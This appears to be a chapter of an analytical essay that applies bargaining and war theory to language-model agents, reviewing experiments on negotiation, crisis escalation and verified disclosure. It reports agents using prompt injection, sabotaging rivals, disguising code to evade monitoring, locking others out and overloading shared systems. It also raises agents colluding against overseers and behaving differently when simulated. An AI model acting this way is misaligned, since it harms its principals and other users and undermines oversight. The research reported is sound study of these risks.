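The instructions people write for their agents can also determine whether talks fail. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caosun and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which 278 people from more than 40 countries wrote prompts for negotiating agents. Each agent bargained with every other agent over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job offer. The private information was how each side valued the terms. MIT Sloan (2026) announced the study's publication in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in June. The earlier version covers 180,098 negotiations.

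A language model rated each prompt separately for warmth (friendliness and interest in the other side's needs) and dominance (firmness and insistence on one's own needs). Agents with dominant prompts were more likely to reach an impasse, but they got better terms than other agents when they made a deal. In price negotiations, the better terms outweighed the failed deals, so dominant agents did better on average, but they had no clear overall advantage in negotiations with several issues.

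Warm agents reached more deals and earned more overall. In the negotiations with several issues, however, they earned fewer points per completed deal than colder agents, and their advantage came from avoiding impasses. A dominant agent takes much the same gamble as A does with its low offer, and the result depends on how often the other side refuses.

The participants chose their own wording, so warm prompts may have differed from cold ones in other ways that also helped. Some agents did well with methods that have no counterpart in human bargaining, such as prompt injection, in which an agent's message contains text meant to act as an instruction to the other model. MIT Sloan calls such methods potentially "highly effective". An honesty score based on claims about prices would not detect this form of manipulation.

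### Unequal models

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) used real goods and money. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees told a Claude model what they wanted to sell and buy and at what prices. Their agents then bargained in an office marketplace without further human involvement and made 186 deals worth just over $4,000. The employees' price limits were the main private information.

Anthropic also ran three simulated copies of the market. In two of the four runs, each participant had an even chance of being represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then the company's most capable model, or by Claude Haiku 4.5, its smallest. Participants completed about two more deals with Opus than with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. The same broken bicycle sold for $65 with Opus as the seller's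 agent and $38 with Haiku.

Participants hardly noticed a difference between Opus and Haiku. On a fairness scale where 4 is neutral, they rated deals 4.05 on average for Opus and 4.06 for Haiku. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed run and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 preferred those of their Haiku run, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

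An owner may therefore be unable to tell from a deal that its agent bargained badly. However, this experiment compared two models from one company. The supply-contract results suggest that a more capable model from one company will not always get better terms from another company's model.

In Anthropic's marketplace, telling an agent to bargain aggressively had no statistically significant effect on sales or prices. This seems to conflict with the competition's findings on dominance, but an experiment with 69 people could easily miss a modest effect. The marketplace was also friendly, with agents acting for colleagues and able to look for another buyer or seller if talks failed.

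### Agents that reveal too much

A negotiating agent has to know its owner's limits to respect them, so it can also reveal them. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2026) report in *Loyal Agents* that GPT-5.5 disclosed a user's budget and lease constraints during a rental negotiation. To measure such leaks, they had a second language model read an agent's reply and guess the owner's private facts. A judge scored how much the guesses recovered, giving more weight to the more damaging facts. The results combine bargaining with seeking redress and getting past gatekeepers, so they are only a rough guide to negotiation.

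By this measure, Claude Opus 4.8 leaked 11 percent and GPT-5.5 leaked 19 percent. Small open models leaked much more until Huang and colleagues trained them with a reward for advancing the owner's task and a penalty for whatever the second model could guess.

| Model | Leakage before training | Leakage after | Progress on the task before | Progress after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 58% | 19% | 52% | 60% |
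| Llama-3.1-8B | 37% | 6% | 58% | 63% |
| Marin-8B | 57% | 13% | 51% | 62% |

The trained agents protected their owners without lying more. False or misleading statements appeared in at most 3.1 percent of replies, and about as often before training as after. Miceli-Barone and colleagues' agents became less honest when profit was their only reward, so the choice of reward may matter. Instructing a model to be loyal was less dependable than training. It halved Llama's leakage but barely changed Marin's.

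Keeping secrets is not always better for the agents as a group. Suppose q is 0.6 and weak B's agent reveals its weakness 30 percent of the time, while strong B has no weakness to reveal. If A knows this, it takes silence as evidence of strength and raises q to about 0.68, just above the threshold of 2/3. A then offers 0.6 to a silent B and 0.2 to a B that has revealed its weakness. B accepts in either case, so there is no fight.

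Even weak B gains on average, expecting 0.48 instead of the 0.2 it would get if it never leaked and A always made the low offer. A also gains slightly, and strong B gets 0.6 either way. If training cut weak B's leaks to 10 percent, silence would raise q only to 0.625. A would then go back to the low offer, and they would fight whenever B was strong.

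## When do language-model agents threaten and fight?

The worst the agents in those negotiations could do to each other was walk away. In several experiments from 2026, language-model agents could also attack a rival, sabotage its work or threaten it, and they often did, in one case without any instruction to compete. But none of these experiments hid how strong the rival was, so they test the theory about A and B only indirectly.

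### Attack or hold back

In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, Chupilkin (2026) had copies of the same model play a game against each other. In each period, every agent chooses whether to attack or do nothing without seeing the others' choices, and the game ends as soon as anyone attacks. The best outcome for an agent is attacking while its opponent does nothing, followed by neither attacking, then both attacking, and finally doing nothing while its opponent attacks. The prompt gives this ranking without numerical payoffs.

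All games stopped after ten periods if nobody had attacked. In the baseline condition, two agents played without knowing when the game would end and without seeing each other's messages. The other three conditions each changed one thing. In one, a third agent played; in another, the two agents were told that there would be exactly ten periods; and in the third, they could post public messages. Each of the four models played 20 games in each condition, for a total of 80 games per condition.

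| Games that ended in an attack | Baseline | Third agent | Known end | Public messages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 95% | 100% | 100% | 90% |
| Gemini | 90% | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 75% | 95% | 100% | 30% |
| Claude Sonnet | 0% | 30% | 100% | 0% |
| All four models | 65% | 81.3% | 100% | 42.5% |

Knowing that the game would end after the tenth period had the largest effect on the agents, although the games were not scheduled to be shorter than in the baseline. Of the 80 games, 60 ended in the first period. Chupilkin explains this by backward induction. In the tenth period, an agent has no future peace to protect, so it does better by attacking. If both agents foresee this, they have no reason to hold back in the ninth period either, and so on back to the first. Several agents gave this argument in their private notes.

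The argument works if only the final outcome counts, but it can fail if payoffs add up across periods, because an attack also gives up the payoffs from every period that would have followed. Suppose the four outcomes are worth 3, 2, 1 and 0 in each period. Two agents that attack only in the tenth period get 19 each, while an agent that attacks in the first gets at most 3. Nine periods of peace can then be an equilibrium even if the agents know when the game will end. The prompt does not specify whether payoffs add up, so the models may have used a textbook argument that did not quite fit the game.

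Across all four models, the share of agents that attacked rose from 49 percent in the baseline to 62 percent in games with three agents. Sonnet never attacked in the baseline but did so in 30 percent of games with three agents. Having an extra agent that could start a war therefore doesn't fully explain the increase in wars.

Public messages reduced the number of wars, but probably not because of their content. Agents could read their opponents' messages only from the second period on, and nearly every war began in the first. There were 51 first-period wars in the baseline and 33 with messages, and one later war in each condition. The agents must have held back more at the start because they expected to be able to talk, or because the changed prompt made them approach the game differently. Chupilkin argues that messages helped agents build trust and shared rules. For example, one GPT-5 agent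 proposed that neither side should attack without announcing it a period in advance. But peace was nearly as durable without messages. Of the 29 baseline games with no first-period war, 28 stayed peaceful to the end.

Strength played no part in this game. All agents had the same payoffs, knew it, and had nothing to divide, so an attack did not enforce a demand. The wars are closer to Fearon's commitment problem, since neither agent could commit to not striking first.

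### Crises with a deadline

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave agents more choices and more time. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. Each pair of models met in six games and each model played one game against itself, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. The options ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. Payne scored each option on a scale from −95 to 1,000, but the models saw only verbal descriptions.

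In each turn, an agent assessed the situation, forecast its rival's next move, and chose a public signal and an action. The signal stated what the agent intended to do, but the agent could act differently. Both sides acted simultaneously. Occasionally the simulation replaced an action with a more severe one, and only the side whose action was replaced knew this was an accident.

Claude and GPT-5.2 did what they had signalled 72 to 75 percent of the time, and Gemini did so half the time. Claude was most reliable when little was at stake. Its mildest actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time, but 60 percent of its most severe actions went beyond what it had signalled.

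These figures cover all signals, including peaceful ones, so they do not directly show how often the agents carried out their threats. The breakdown for Claude also sorts moves by how severe the action was. If Claude threatened a nuclear strike and then did something mild, the move would count as a mild action that fell short of its signal. Measuring how often threats were empty would require sorting the moves by signal.

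Rivals reduced their level of force after only 25 percent of the 268 nuclear-level moves, which included threats and strikes. Payne concludes that nuclear threats provoked escalation more often than compliance. However, agents tended to make these moves in crises that were already severe, when the rival might have escalated anyway. A fairer test would compare similar crises with and without a nuclear threat.

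No agent chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. The mildest option they chose was returning to the starting position, which accounted for 6.9 percent of moves. Even a believable threat leads only to a fight if the target never considers conceding.

Deadlines changed GPT-5.2's behaviour most. In games without a deadline, it lost all four of its contests with other models, and its median peak escalation was 175, the level of nuclear posturing. With a deadline, it won six of eight, and its median peak rose to 900, beyond the threat of an all-out nuclear strike. Claude won all six of its games without a deadline but only two of six with one. Half of the 12 games with a deadline ended within two turns of the deadline.

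All-out nuclear war occurred three times, always in games with a deadline. Gemini chose it once. GPT-5.2 reached it twice because accidents escalated its already severe choices. One was a final nuclear warning, and the other was a large nuclear campaign that it described as "strictly limited" to military targets.

The campaign followed 18 turns in which GPT-5.2 mostly held back. In the last of these, it announced a major escalation but took only conventional action. Gemini predicted restraint again and was unprepared for the strike. The sequence resembles the feigned weakness that Slantchev describes, but Payne leaves open whether GPT-5.2 planned the deception or changed its behaviour when the deadline arrived.

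Deadlines varied only between scenarios, so some other difference between the scenarios could have caused the change. Payne acknowledges this but thinks it unlikely, because each model behaved consistently across scenarios of the same kind. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would test whether the deadline caused the change.

### Threats over road space

Neither of these experiments measured how often agents make threats while bargaining. *Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) comes closer. One agent represented autonomous vehicles and the other human-driven vehicles, and both ran on Gemma3-12B, a small model. In each of up to five rounds, each agent recorded a private target and note, then publicly claimed a share of the road. They reached a deal if their claims added up to no more than 1. If they reached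 no deal, each group of vehicles got a share in proportion to its density, which both agents knew. Each round of delay reduced the value of the result by 10 percent.

The agents reached a deal in 69.4 percent of 1,080 trials. Two agents told to get as much road as possible agreed about 30 percent of the time, while two told to be fair almost always agreed. Agreement was also less common when the two groups had equal densities.

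Zhou and colleagues had the same model classify every note and message, including by whether it contained a threat. A prediction that talks would fail counted as a threat only if the agent used it as leverage.

By this standard, only 16 of 4,958 private notes contained a threat. Public threats were more common. When an agent's private note expressed an intention to make the opponent concede, its public message was a threat 9.3 percent of the time, which amounts to about 160 messages, or 3 percent of all turns. An agent can therefore threaten its opponent without mentioning a threat in its private note.

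Zhou and colleagues consider threats too rare to show whether they affected the outcome. They also report a broader pattern, in which one agent criticises or pressures the other, which responds by raising its claim. This happened in all 330 failed negotiations and only 2.7 percent of successful ones. But failed negotiations always lasted five rounds, which gave the pattern more chances to occur, and rising claims are part of what makes a negotiation fail.

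In one failed negotiation, the agent for autonomous vehicles lowered its claim from 0.85 to 0.65, while the agent for human-driven vehicles raised its own from 0.30 to 0.50. The second agent moved last in every round and could have secured 0.35 at the end by reducing its claim, but it held out for 0.50 and got the fallback share of 0.22. Both agents knew how the fallback worked, so hidden strength cannot explain this failure. The second agent wrote at length in its notes about not giving in to pressure. A stubborn type in Abreu and Gul's model would also hold out, but doing so in the last round could not bring a later concession.

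### Sabotage without a threat

The clearest case of unprompted conflict comes from Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026). The company gave three copies of a Claude model the same server program to rewrite, each in a different programming language. At first, none of the agents knew the others existed. The company ran 120 episodes of up to four hours with each model.

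Agents running on every model tested quickly assumed that the other agents were obstructing them on purpose. They disabled each other's accounts, wrote scripts that repeatedly shut down rival programs, and disguised their code as another agent's. One agent planned to pass its program off as a rival's so that the rival's monitoring software would leave it alone. Such tactics depend on secrecy, so an agent that used them had little reason to threaten its rivals first.

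Some episodes ended when one agent locked the others out or when all but one gave up. In others, the agents realised that they had received conflicting instructions, agreed to a truce and asked a person to decide. Most episodes with the older models Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unresolved after four hours. Mythos 5, a newer model, reached a truce in 98 percent of its episodes, but Mythos models often locked the others out first and restored their access later. Anthropic concludes that more capable agents are not necessarily more cooperative and can use force more quickly.

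A program written in one language could not satisfy three agents with different instructions, so they had no obvious way to divide the prize. Fearon's states could solve this problem by compensating one another, but these agents had no authority to accept compensation on their users' behalf. Asking a person to choose was probably their best peaceful option.

Agents can also waste a shared resource without treating each other as enemies. When Anthropic had agents submit jobs to a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with automated requests, up to 30 a second. One run produced 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. An agent that sends fewer requests only leaves more room for the others, so each has reason to keep sending them.

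Openly unequal power can make this kind of waste worse. In *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026), four agents draw on a shared pool that doubles after each round, up to a limit. When GPT-5 agents had equal rights, they kept the pool going for all 12 rounds in each of five runs. When one of them, the "king", could act last and take everything the others had left, the pool collapsed in every run, after about four rounds on average. The four agents together then earned an average of 185, so even the king earned less than the 231 that each agent had earned with equal rights. GPT-4o, an older model, kept the pool going in both versions, so unequal power does not always lead to collapse.

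### Did uncertainty about strength matter?

| Experiment | What an agent could not see | Where conflict or waste was greater |
|---|---|---|
| Chupilkin | Its rivals' next moves and, in most conditions, the length of the game | With a known end or a third agent |
| Payne | How far its rival would go, and whether a move was an accident | With a deadline, for GPT-5.2 |
| Zhou and colleagues | Its rival's instructions and target share | With aggressive instructions or equal densities |
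| Anthropic | That it had rivals, and what their instructions were | With older models |
| Borah | In one version, the true size of the pool | With one openly dominant agent |

None of these experiments varied how much an agent knew about its rival's strength. Payne's agents discussed both sides' military power in their notes, sometimes with exact percentages. Their main uncertainty was about the rival's willingness to use that power, which is closer to hidden resolve than to hidden strength. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 gained nothing from its larger nuclear arsenal because its opponents did not expect it to use it.

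The results are consistent with the screening theory but do not test it, because no experiment varied anything equivalent to q, the probability that B is strong. The finding about messages does not contradict Fearon's result that talk cannot change A's offer, because that result concerns claims about a hidden type, and agents in Chupilkin's game have no type to reveal. They may still need to reassure each other that both will choose peace if peaceful periods add up.

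Evidence on whether the agents updated their beliefs is limited. In Chupilkin's baseline, nearly all attacks came before an agent had seen its opponent act. Payne's agents did learn from their rivals' past behaviour, and their forecasts were fairly accurate in games without a deadline. Claude's were off by an average of 85 points on the scale that ran to 1,000. Near a deadline, the forecasts could be badly wrong. Gemini noted that GPT-5.2's empty threats might conceal a real strike, but still predicted a milder action.

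A rational agent could also make this mistake if it misunderstood how the deadline affected its rival. Suppose q starts at 0.25, a weak B always holds back, and a strong B holds back on three turns out of four. After 17 turns of restraint, A should put q at about 0.003. But if a strong B always waits until the last turn to attack, A learns nothing from those 17 turns and should keep q at 0.25. To judge whether an agent updated correctly, researchers would need to know how its opponent chose its moves, as Zhang and colleagues did when they had language models negotiate with a scripted program.

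Anthropic's agents first believed their rivals were saboteurs, but those that reached a truce came to see their rivals as agents following other instructions. The truces suggest that learning why a rival is in the way can end a conflict even when no agent learns anything new about strength.

Chupilkin lists private information about resolve or capabilities as a topic for future study. A suitable experiment would tell one agent its chance of winning a fight and let the two agents divide a prize before either attacked. The other agent would see that chance in only half of the games. If fights were more common in the games where the chance was hidden, hidden strength would be the likely cause.

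### Objections and replies

A model may attack because it is playing a role. Chupilkin's prompt offered only two actions, one labelled "ATTACK". Payne's prompts described one leader as unpredictable, and a Claude agent in that role wrote of exploiting its "unpredictable reputation". In the scenarios about rising and declining powers, agents always argued for acting before the balance of power shifted, much as Fearon's theory of preventive war predicts. But in at least one scenario, the agent playing the rising state read in its prompt that its opportunity might not come again, so part of the argument came from the prompt.

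The fictional ending also matters because an agent that launches a nuclear strike on the last turn of a simulation faces no retaliation, whereas an agent in a real dispute would still face the consequences.

Payne replies that nobody proposes letting language models make nuclear decisions, and that the simulation is useful for studying strategy if researchers check how closely the models' reasoning resembles people's. Chupilkin similarly presents the game as a way to explore theories, not a forecast of what states would do. These replies address the use of models as stand-ins for people, but are less helpful for predicting what an AI agent would do on its own account. Anthropic's experiment is better evidence of that because its agents had ordinary programming tasks and turned to sabotage though nobody asked them to play an enemy.

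The samples are also small, especially for individual models. Sonnet started no wars in 20 baseline games, but a model that starts a war in one game out of ten on average would have about a 12 percent chance of starting none in 20. Payne's comparison of GPT-5.2 with and without deadlines uses 12 games against other models. Borah ran each condition only five times.

Chupilkin ran three checks to address the concern about samples. Adding a third agent and having a known end each led to more wars for every model, while messages did not increase wars for any model. The order of the four conditions stayed the same when he left out any one model. In a regression that allowed for differences between models, messages reduced war by 22.5 percentage points, with a standard error of 5.8. These checks make it unlikely that chance or a single model explains the main results.

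All of Chupilkin's games used the same basic prompt, so they cannot show whether different wording would change the results. He argues that testing every possible wording is impossible and that even small changes might turn the game into a different one. That is reasonable, but it would still be informative to test a few changes, such as replacing "attack" with a neutral word or stating whether payoffs add up across periods. If either change removed the effect of knowing when the game ends, the models would have been responding to the wording rather than to the incentives he meant to study.

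The agents' explanations may not give the real reasons for their actions. Chupilkin prompted the agents to give their action first and their reasoning last, so an agent that followed this order wrote its explanation after making its choice. Long peaceful games also produced many more explanations than games with a war in the first period. Based on Chupilkin's counts of when games ended, about 84 percent of the baseline explanations came from games without a war, so the finding that half of the explanations favoured cooperation is weak evidence of why agents attacked.

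Chupilkin, like Zhou and colleagues, says that private notes are generated text and not a direct view of how a model decides. Chupilkin still considers the notes useful because their content changed along with behaviour. Arguments from backward induction rose from 1.2 percent of notes in the baseline to 27.3 percent when the agents knew when the game would end. But the prompt for that condition mentioned the ten periods, which could have affected the notes and the actions separately. Payne's agents wrote their assessments and forecasts before acting, so the reasoning could guide the action. Researchers could test this by replacing an agent's forecast before it acts and seeing whether its choice changes.

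## Can agents reveal their strength without being exploited?

A and B risk a fight because A cannot check whether B is strong. Suppose instead that B can prove its strength without losing anything, perhaps by letting A inspect its machines, and that A knows this. Suppose also that once A knows whether B is strong or weak, they split equally what they save by not fighting, so a strong B gets 0.7 and a weak B gets 0.3.

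Strong B will then prove its strength. Weak B would like A to stay uncertain, but A can infer weakness from its silence, because a strong B would have offered proof. A learns B's type either way, and they don't fight at any value of q. Economists call this *unraveling*. The argument goes back to 1981 papers by Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom.

Suppose B's chance of winning is equally likely to be 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75, and A gives a silent B a share equal to the average chance of winning among the types that stay silent. If every type stayed silent, that share would be 0.5, so the strongest type does better by proving its strength and getting 0.75. The average among the remaining types is then 0.375, so the middle type does better by proving its strength and getting 0.5. Only the weakest type stays silent, and A gives it 0.25.

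*Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2022) cites a theorem by Hagenbach and colleagues that guarantees full disclosure if there is no cycle of types in which each wants to be mistaken for the next. Here only weak B wants to be mistaken for another type, so the condition holds. When a strong agent gains by feigning weakness, as in Slantchev's model, each type may want to be mistaken for the other, in which case the theorem no longer guarantees disclosure.

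### Why agents may stay silent

Unraveling also depends on a strong B gaining something from disclosure. If A makes a single final offer, it gives a proven strong B only 0.6, which B could get by fighting. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) examines games of this kind, in which an agent that reveals everything gets no more than its outside option. The paper finds that, in some equilibria, being able to show evidence even leaves that agent worse off than having no evidence to show.

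Being able to prove its strength can lower B's average payoff when q is 0.75. Without any means of proof, A offers B 0.6 whether B is strong or weak. If a strong B can and does prove its strength, A offers only 0.2 to a B that gives no proof. B's average payoff falls from 0.6 to 0.5, and A's rises from 0.4 to 0.5. The two would not have fought anyway, so disclosure only shifts 0.1 from B to A.

Giving only some strong agents a way to prove their strength can be worse than giving it to none. Suppose q is still 0.75, but only half of strong Bs can prove their strength, and all of those do. A silent B is then strong with probability 0.6, which is below the threshold of 2/3, so A makes the low offer. Every strong B without proof refuses it, and the agents fight 37.5 percent of the time.

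Proving strength may also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton add a weak point to Slantchev and Tarar's game, so that one country is unsure both how strong its rival is and which of two places the rival has left vulnerable. A sneak attack on the right place would benefit the country, but it would lose more from a wrong guess than it would gain from a right one. Inspectors who assess the rival's strength would also discover the weak point.

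In the computing cluster, suppose an attack on B's weak point costs B 0.1 and gains A 0.05, while attacking the wrong place costs A 0.08. A blind guess would lose A 0.015 on average, so A does not try one. If B opens its systems for inspection, A learns where to attack and will do so whether or not they settle. Strong B would get 0.6 − 0.1 = 0.5 by disclosing and 0.6 by fighting without disclosing, so it does not disclose. A then again risks a low offer whenever q is below 2/3.

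This also hurts A. At q = 0.6, knowing B's type would raise A's average payoff by 0.12. A would give up an attack worth 0.05 to learn B's type, but B has no reason to believe a promise not to attack, since A could break it after the inspection.

If B could prove its strength without exposing the weak point, unraveling would work again. But this may be hard for an AI agent whose strength and vulnerabilities are part of the same code or neural network. DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a case in which the secret is the source of the strength. A village's warriors are stronger the higher they camp on a mountain, so proving their strength also helps the enemy find them.

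### Disclosure with conditions attached

DiGiovanni and Clifton's solution is *conditional disclosure*, in which an agent reveals its type only to a counterpart that is verifiably bound to use the information in an agreed way. Each agent, knowing its own type, submits a *commitment device* before seeing the others' devices. The device contains a disclosure rule, which determines who learns the agent's type, and an action rule, which determines what the agent does.

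The agents need a target plan that assigns each of them an action for each combination of types. In the proposed equilibrium, each device discloses its owner's type to any agent that has submitted the matching device. If all the devices match, the devices carry out the plan. If one agent deviates, the others share their types only with each other and punish the deviator.

Their theorem gives two conditions for an outcome to be an equilibrium. Some joint plan must be able to produce it. Each type of each agent must also expect at least as much from it as from facing the others' harshest punishment. If x is what agent j expects from the plan when its type is t, the second condition is

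x(t) ≥ the most that type t can expect against the punishment.

The same punishment has to work against every type of the deviator, because the others don't know which type they are punishing.

In the proof, if all the devices match, everyone learns everyone's type, so the agents can carry out any plan that depends on types. If agent j deviates, the rest still know each other's types and can coordinate the punishment. Agent j then gets at most the right-hand side of the condition, which is no more than the plan would have given it, so no type of any agent gains by deviating. Conversely, if some type expected less from an outcome than it could get against any punishment, it would submit a different device, so the outcome could not be an equilibrium.

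The theorem does not require incentive compatibility, unlike a similar result that Françoise Forges proved in 2013 for agents that can commit but cannot prove their types. With verified disclosure, a weak B may still want A to think it is strong, but it cannot prove that it is.

### What A and B could agree on

Suppose A's device offers 0.7 to a proven strong B and 0.3 to a proven weak B, and binds A not to attack the weak point. B's device discloses only if A has submitted this device, and otherwise fights. Strong B gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and weak B gets 0.3 instead of 0.2. A expects 0.7 − 0.4q instead of the 0.6 − 0.4q it would expect from fighting. A and both types of B therefore each gain 0.1 for any q, including values below 1/2, where no voluntary procedure could guarantee peace without proof.

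Compared with a fight, then, everyone gains. Compared with the other arrangements open to them, not everyone does.

| Arrangement at q = 0.25 | Strong B gets | Weak B gets | A gets | Chance of a fight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's low offer, no disclosure | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 25% |
| Best mediator, no disclosure | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.50 | 10% |
| Conditional disclosure, B gets 0.7 or 0.3 | 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0 |
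| Conditional disclosure, B gets 0.7 or 0.2 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.675 | 0 |

A would rather make its own low offer than accept the 0.7 or 0.3 deal. B's device prevents this by refusing any other offer, so A must choose between the deal and a fight worth 0.5. If B could not bind itself to refuse, the agents could use the terms in the last row, which are better for A than its low offer. Weak B would prefer the mediator to either deal, because the mediator sometimes lets it pass for strong.

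The theorem also covers hidden resolve. DiGiovanni and Clifton discuss an all-pay auction between two firms whose private valuations of the prize lie between 0 and 1. In the equilibrium without disclosure, a firm with valuation s bids s²/2 and expects a profit of s²/2. Disclosure alone would not raise this profit. If both valuations were public, the firm with the higher valuation would earn, on average, only the difference between the two valuations, so a firm with valuation s would still expect a profit of s²/2 before learning its rival's valuation.

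With conditional disclosure, the firm with the lower valuation can bid nothing and the other can win with a tiny bid. Each firm's expected payoff is then nearly s², twice as much as before. A firm that loses gets nothing, but it agreed to the arrangement before learning that its rival valued the prize more.

### Programs that read each other

The devices in the theorem recognise each other by identity, which avoids a loop in which each waits for the other's output. Moshe Tennenholtz used the same idea in 2004 for *program equilibrium*, in which each player submits a computer program that can read the other's source code before it acts. In the prisoner's dilemma, a program can cooperate if the other program is an exact copy of itself and defect otherwise. If both players submit this program, they cooperate, and neither can gain by switching to another. But an extra space in one program's code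 would make both defect.

One alternative is for programs to prove things about each other. A program called DupocBot ("Defect Unless Proof of Cooperation") searches for a proof, up to a fixed length, that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Critch and colleagues showed in 2022 that two copies cooperate if the allowed length is large enough. This holds despite an apparent infinite regress, since each copy's cooperation depends on a proof about the other. The reason is Löb's theorem, a result in logic. If a system can prove that a proof of some statement would make the statement true, it can prove the statement. A proof that the two copies cooperate would make them cooperate, so such a proof exists.

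In *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory*, Duclaux, Formenti and colleagues (2026) checked results of this kind with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. They also studied programs with only partial information, namely a probability for each program the opponent might be running. This is more realistic, since an agent may know only that its opponent comes from the same company. In their experiments with the prisoner's dilemma, more transparency allowed more cooperation. They warn that the same transparency could also help agents collude against the people overseeing them.

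Programs can also simulate each other. In Caspar Oesterheld's 2019 method, a program cooperates immediately with a small probability ε. Otherwise it simulates the opponent playing against it and copies the opponent's move. With two players, the chain of simulations eventually ends because one of the simulated programs cooperates immediately. With three, each program simulates two others. *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (2024) shows that each simulation then starts 2 − 2ε new ones on average, so for small ε the number of simulations keeps growing.

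DiGiovanni and Clifton adapt this method to private information. Their program discloses its owner's type and follows the plan if it finds that the others would do the same. A shared random signal makes all programs at the same depth of simulation stop or continue together. The signal does not reveal the depth, because a program that could detect that it was being simulated might follow the plan in the simulation and deviate from it in the real game.

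An agent can still gain slightly by deviating. If the highest payoff in the game is 1, the gain is at most (1 − ε)⁻² − 1, or about 0.02 when ε is 1 percent. The programs are certain to stop, but they may take a long time. DiGiovanni and Clifton's proof relies on the signal triggering a stop at two successive depths, which takes about 10,000 levels on average when ε is 1 percent. The number of calls can multiply at every level, so a practical version would need a way to avoid repeating them.

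Most current agents are also neural networks, not short, readable programs. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models as approximate interpreters of the other side's code. This makes the idea easier to try, but an approximate reading doesn't prove what the other agent will do.

### What current technology can prove

Reading B's source code could reveal B's type before A has disclosed or promised anything. To avoid this, DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest that the agents put copies of themselves in a secure box, where the copies inspect each other and report only what both devices allow. If a copy tries to send out anything else, the box deletes its contents.

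Something close to such a box already exists, called a *trusted execution environment*. It is a protected part of a processor that keeps code and data secret even from the machine's owner. *NDAI Agreements* (Stephenson, Miller and colleagues, 2025) applies it to the case of an inventor who cannot sell an idea without revealing it to a buyer, who could then use it without paying. Each side sends an AI agent into the environment, which releases the invention and the payment together if the agents agree and deletes everything if they don't.

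Stephenson and colleagues recognise that such hardware is not perfectly secure. They therefore split the secret among several providers, so that k of them would have to collude to steal it. If each has a probability p of detection, and detection costs a provider C, their formula for the largest secret that is safe is

C × k × (1 − (1 − p)ᵏ) / (1 − p)ᵏ.

When p is 0.5, a single provider can protect a secret worth up to C, and three can protect one worth up to 21C. Agents should disclose only part of a secret worth more than the limit. For A and B, the limit applies to the value of everything B puts in the box, not just the prize, because A might be able to use B's full source code in every later dispute.

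Stephenson and colleagues also limit the damage from agents' mistakes by capping what the buyer's agent can spend and letting the seller's agent refuse a poor price. The agents must also know that they are in a secure environment. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) describes the environment to a language-model seller in its prompt and asks it to decide what to disclose. Unless an agent can check such a description, an opponent could use a false one to extract the agent's secrets.

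Other methods test resources directly. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (2026) proposes sending a remote machine a batch of fresh computing problems, including large matrix multiplications, then checking the answers and timing them. A machine without powerful graphics processors would have trouble answering fast enough. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) describes certificates that let a verifier check the conclusion of such a timing test against a short summary of the measurements, without rerunning the test or having a graphics processor.

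A *zero-knowledge proof* shows mathematically that a statement is true without revealing anything else. B could use one to show that a confidential inventory lists at least 1,000 processors, but the proof would not show that the processors exist.

| Method | What it can establish about B | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Timed computing problems | B can use at least a certain amount of computing power now | Whether B has more, or has only borrowed it for the test |
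| Certificate for a timing test | The conclusion follows from the recorded summary | Whether B recorded the measurements honestly |
| Trusted execution environment | A particular program ran, and its data stayed inside, if the hardware is secure | Whether the data were true, and what B runs elsewhere |
| Zero-knowledge proof | A statement about B's data or program is true | Whether the data describe real machines |

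None of these methods can easily show that B has no hidden reserves. This matters less here because a strong B only has to show that it has *at least* a certain amount, which a weak B cannot do. It would matter more if A were worried that a strong B was pretending to be weak.

A larger difficulty is that B's chance of winning depends on its software and A's defences as well as on its computing power. A mock contest like the one Kalai and Kalai suggest for wrestlers would measure that chance more directly, but it might also reveal how B fights.

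### Where the agreement could fail

The agents have to roughly agree on what the evidence means. After B has proved how many machines it has, A accepts a share of 0.3 only if it thinks an opponent with that many machines would win at least 60 percent of fights. B accepts the remaining 0.7 only if it thinks it would win at most 80 percent. They can therefore disagree modestly about the odds and still reach this deal, but A would refuse it if it thought B would win only half the time.

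The theorem also assumes a common prior, because agents compare the plan with a punishment whose result depends on unknown types. This assumption matters little for the deal between A and B. The deal gives A 0.1 more than a fight against either type, so A prefers it to fighting even if its estimate of q is badly wrong. The prior does matter if A's alternative is a low offer rather than a fight, because the value of that offer depends on how often B accepts.

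Binding A is harder. DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent must show that the code it discloses really controls its behaviour. Otherwise, A could disclose a harmless program and attack with another. A's promise must also last as long as B's weak point does, since A will still remember where the weak point is after they have divided the block.

Many plans satisfy the theorem, and the theorem does not determine which one the agents should choose. B's share could be anywhere in the bargaining range for its type. If A's device requires a share of 0.65 for strong B and B's requires 0.7, each treats the other as a deviator, and the agents fight because their commitments are incompatible. Programs that check each other's behaviour can work despite differences in code, but they still need the same target. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore think developers may have to coordinate on both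 the targets and the form of the devices.

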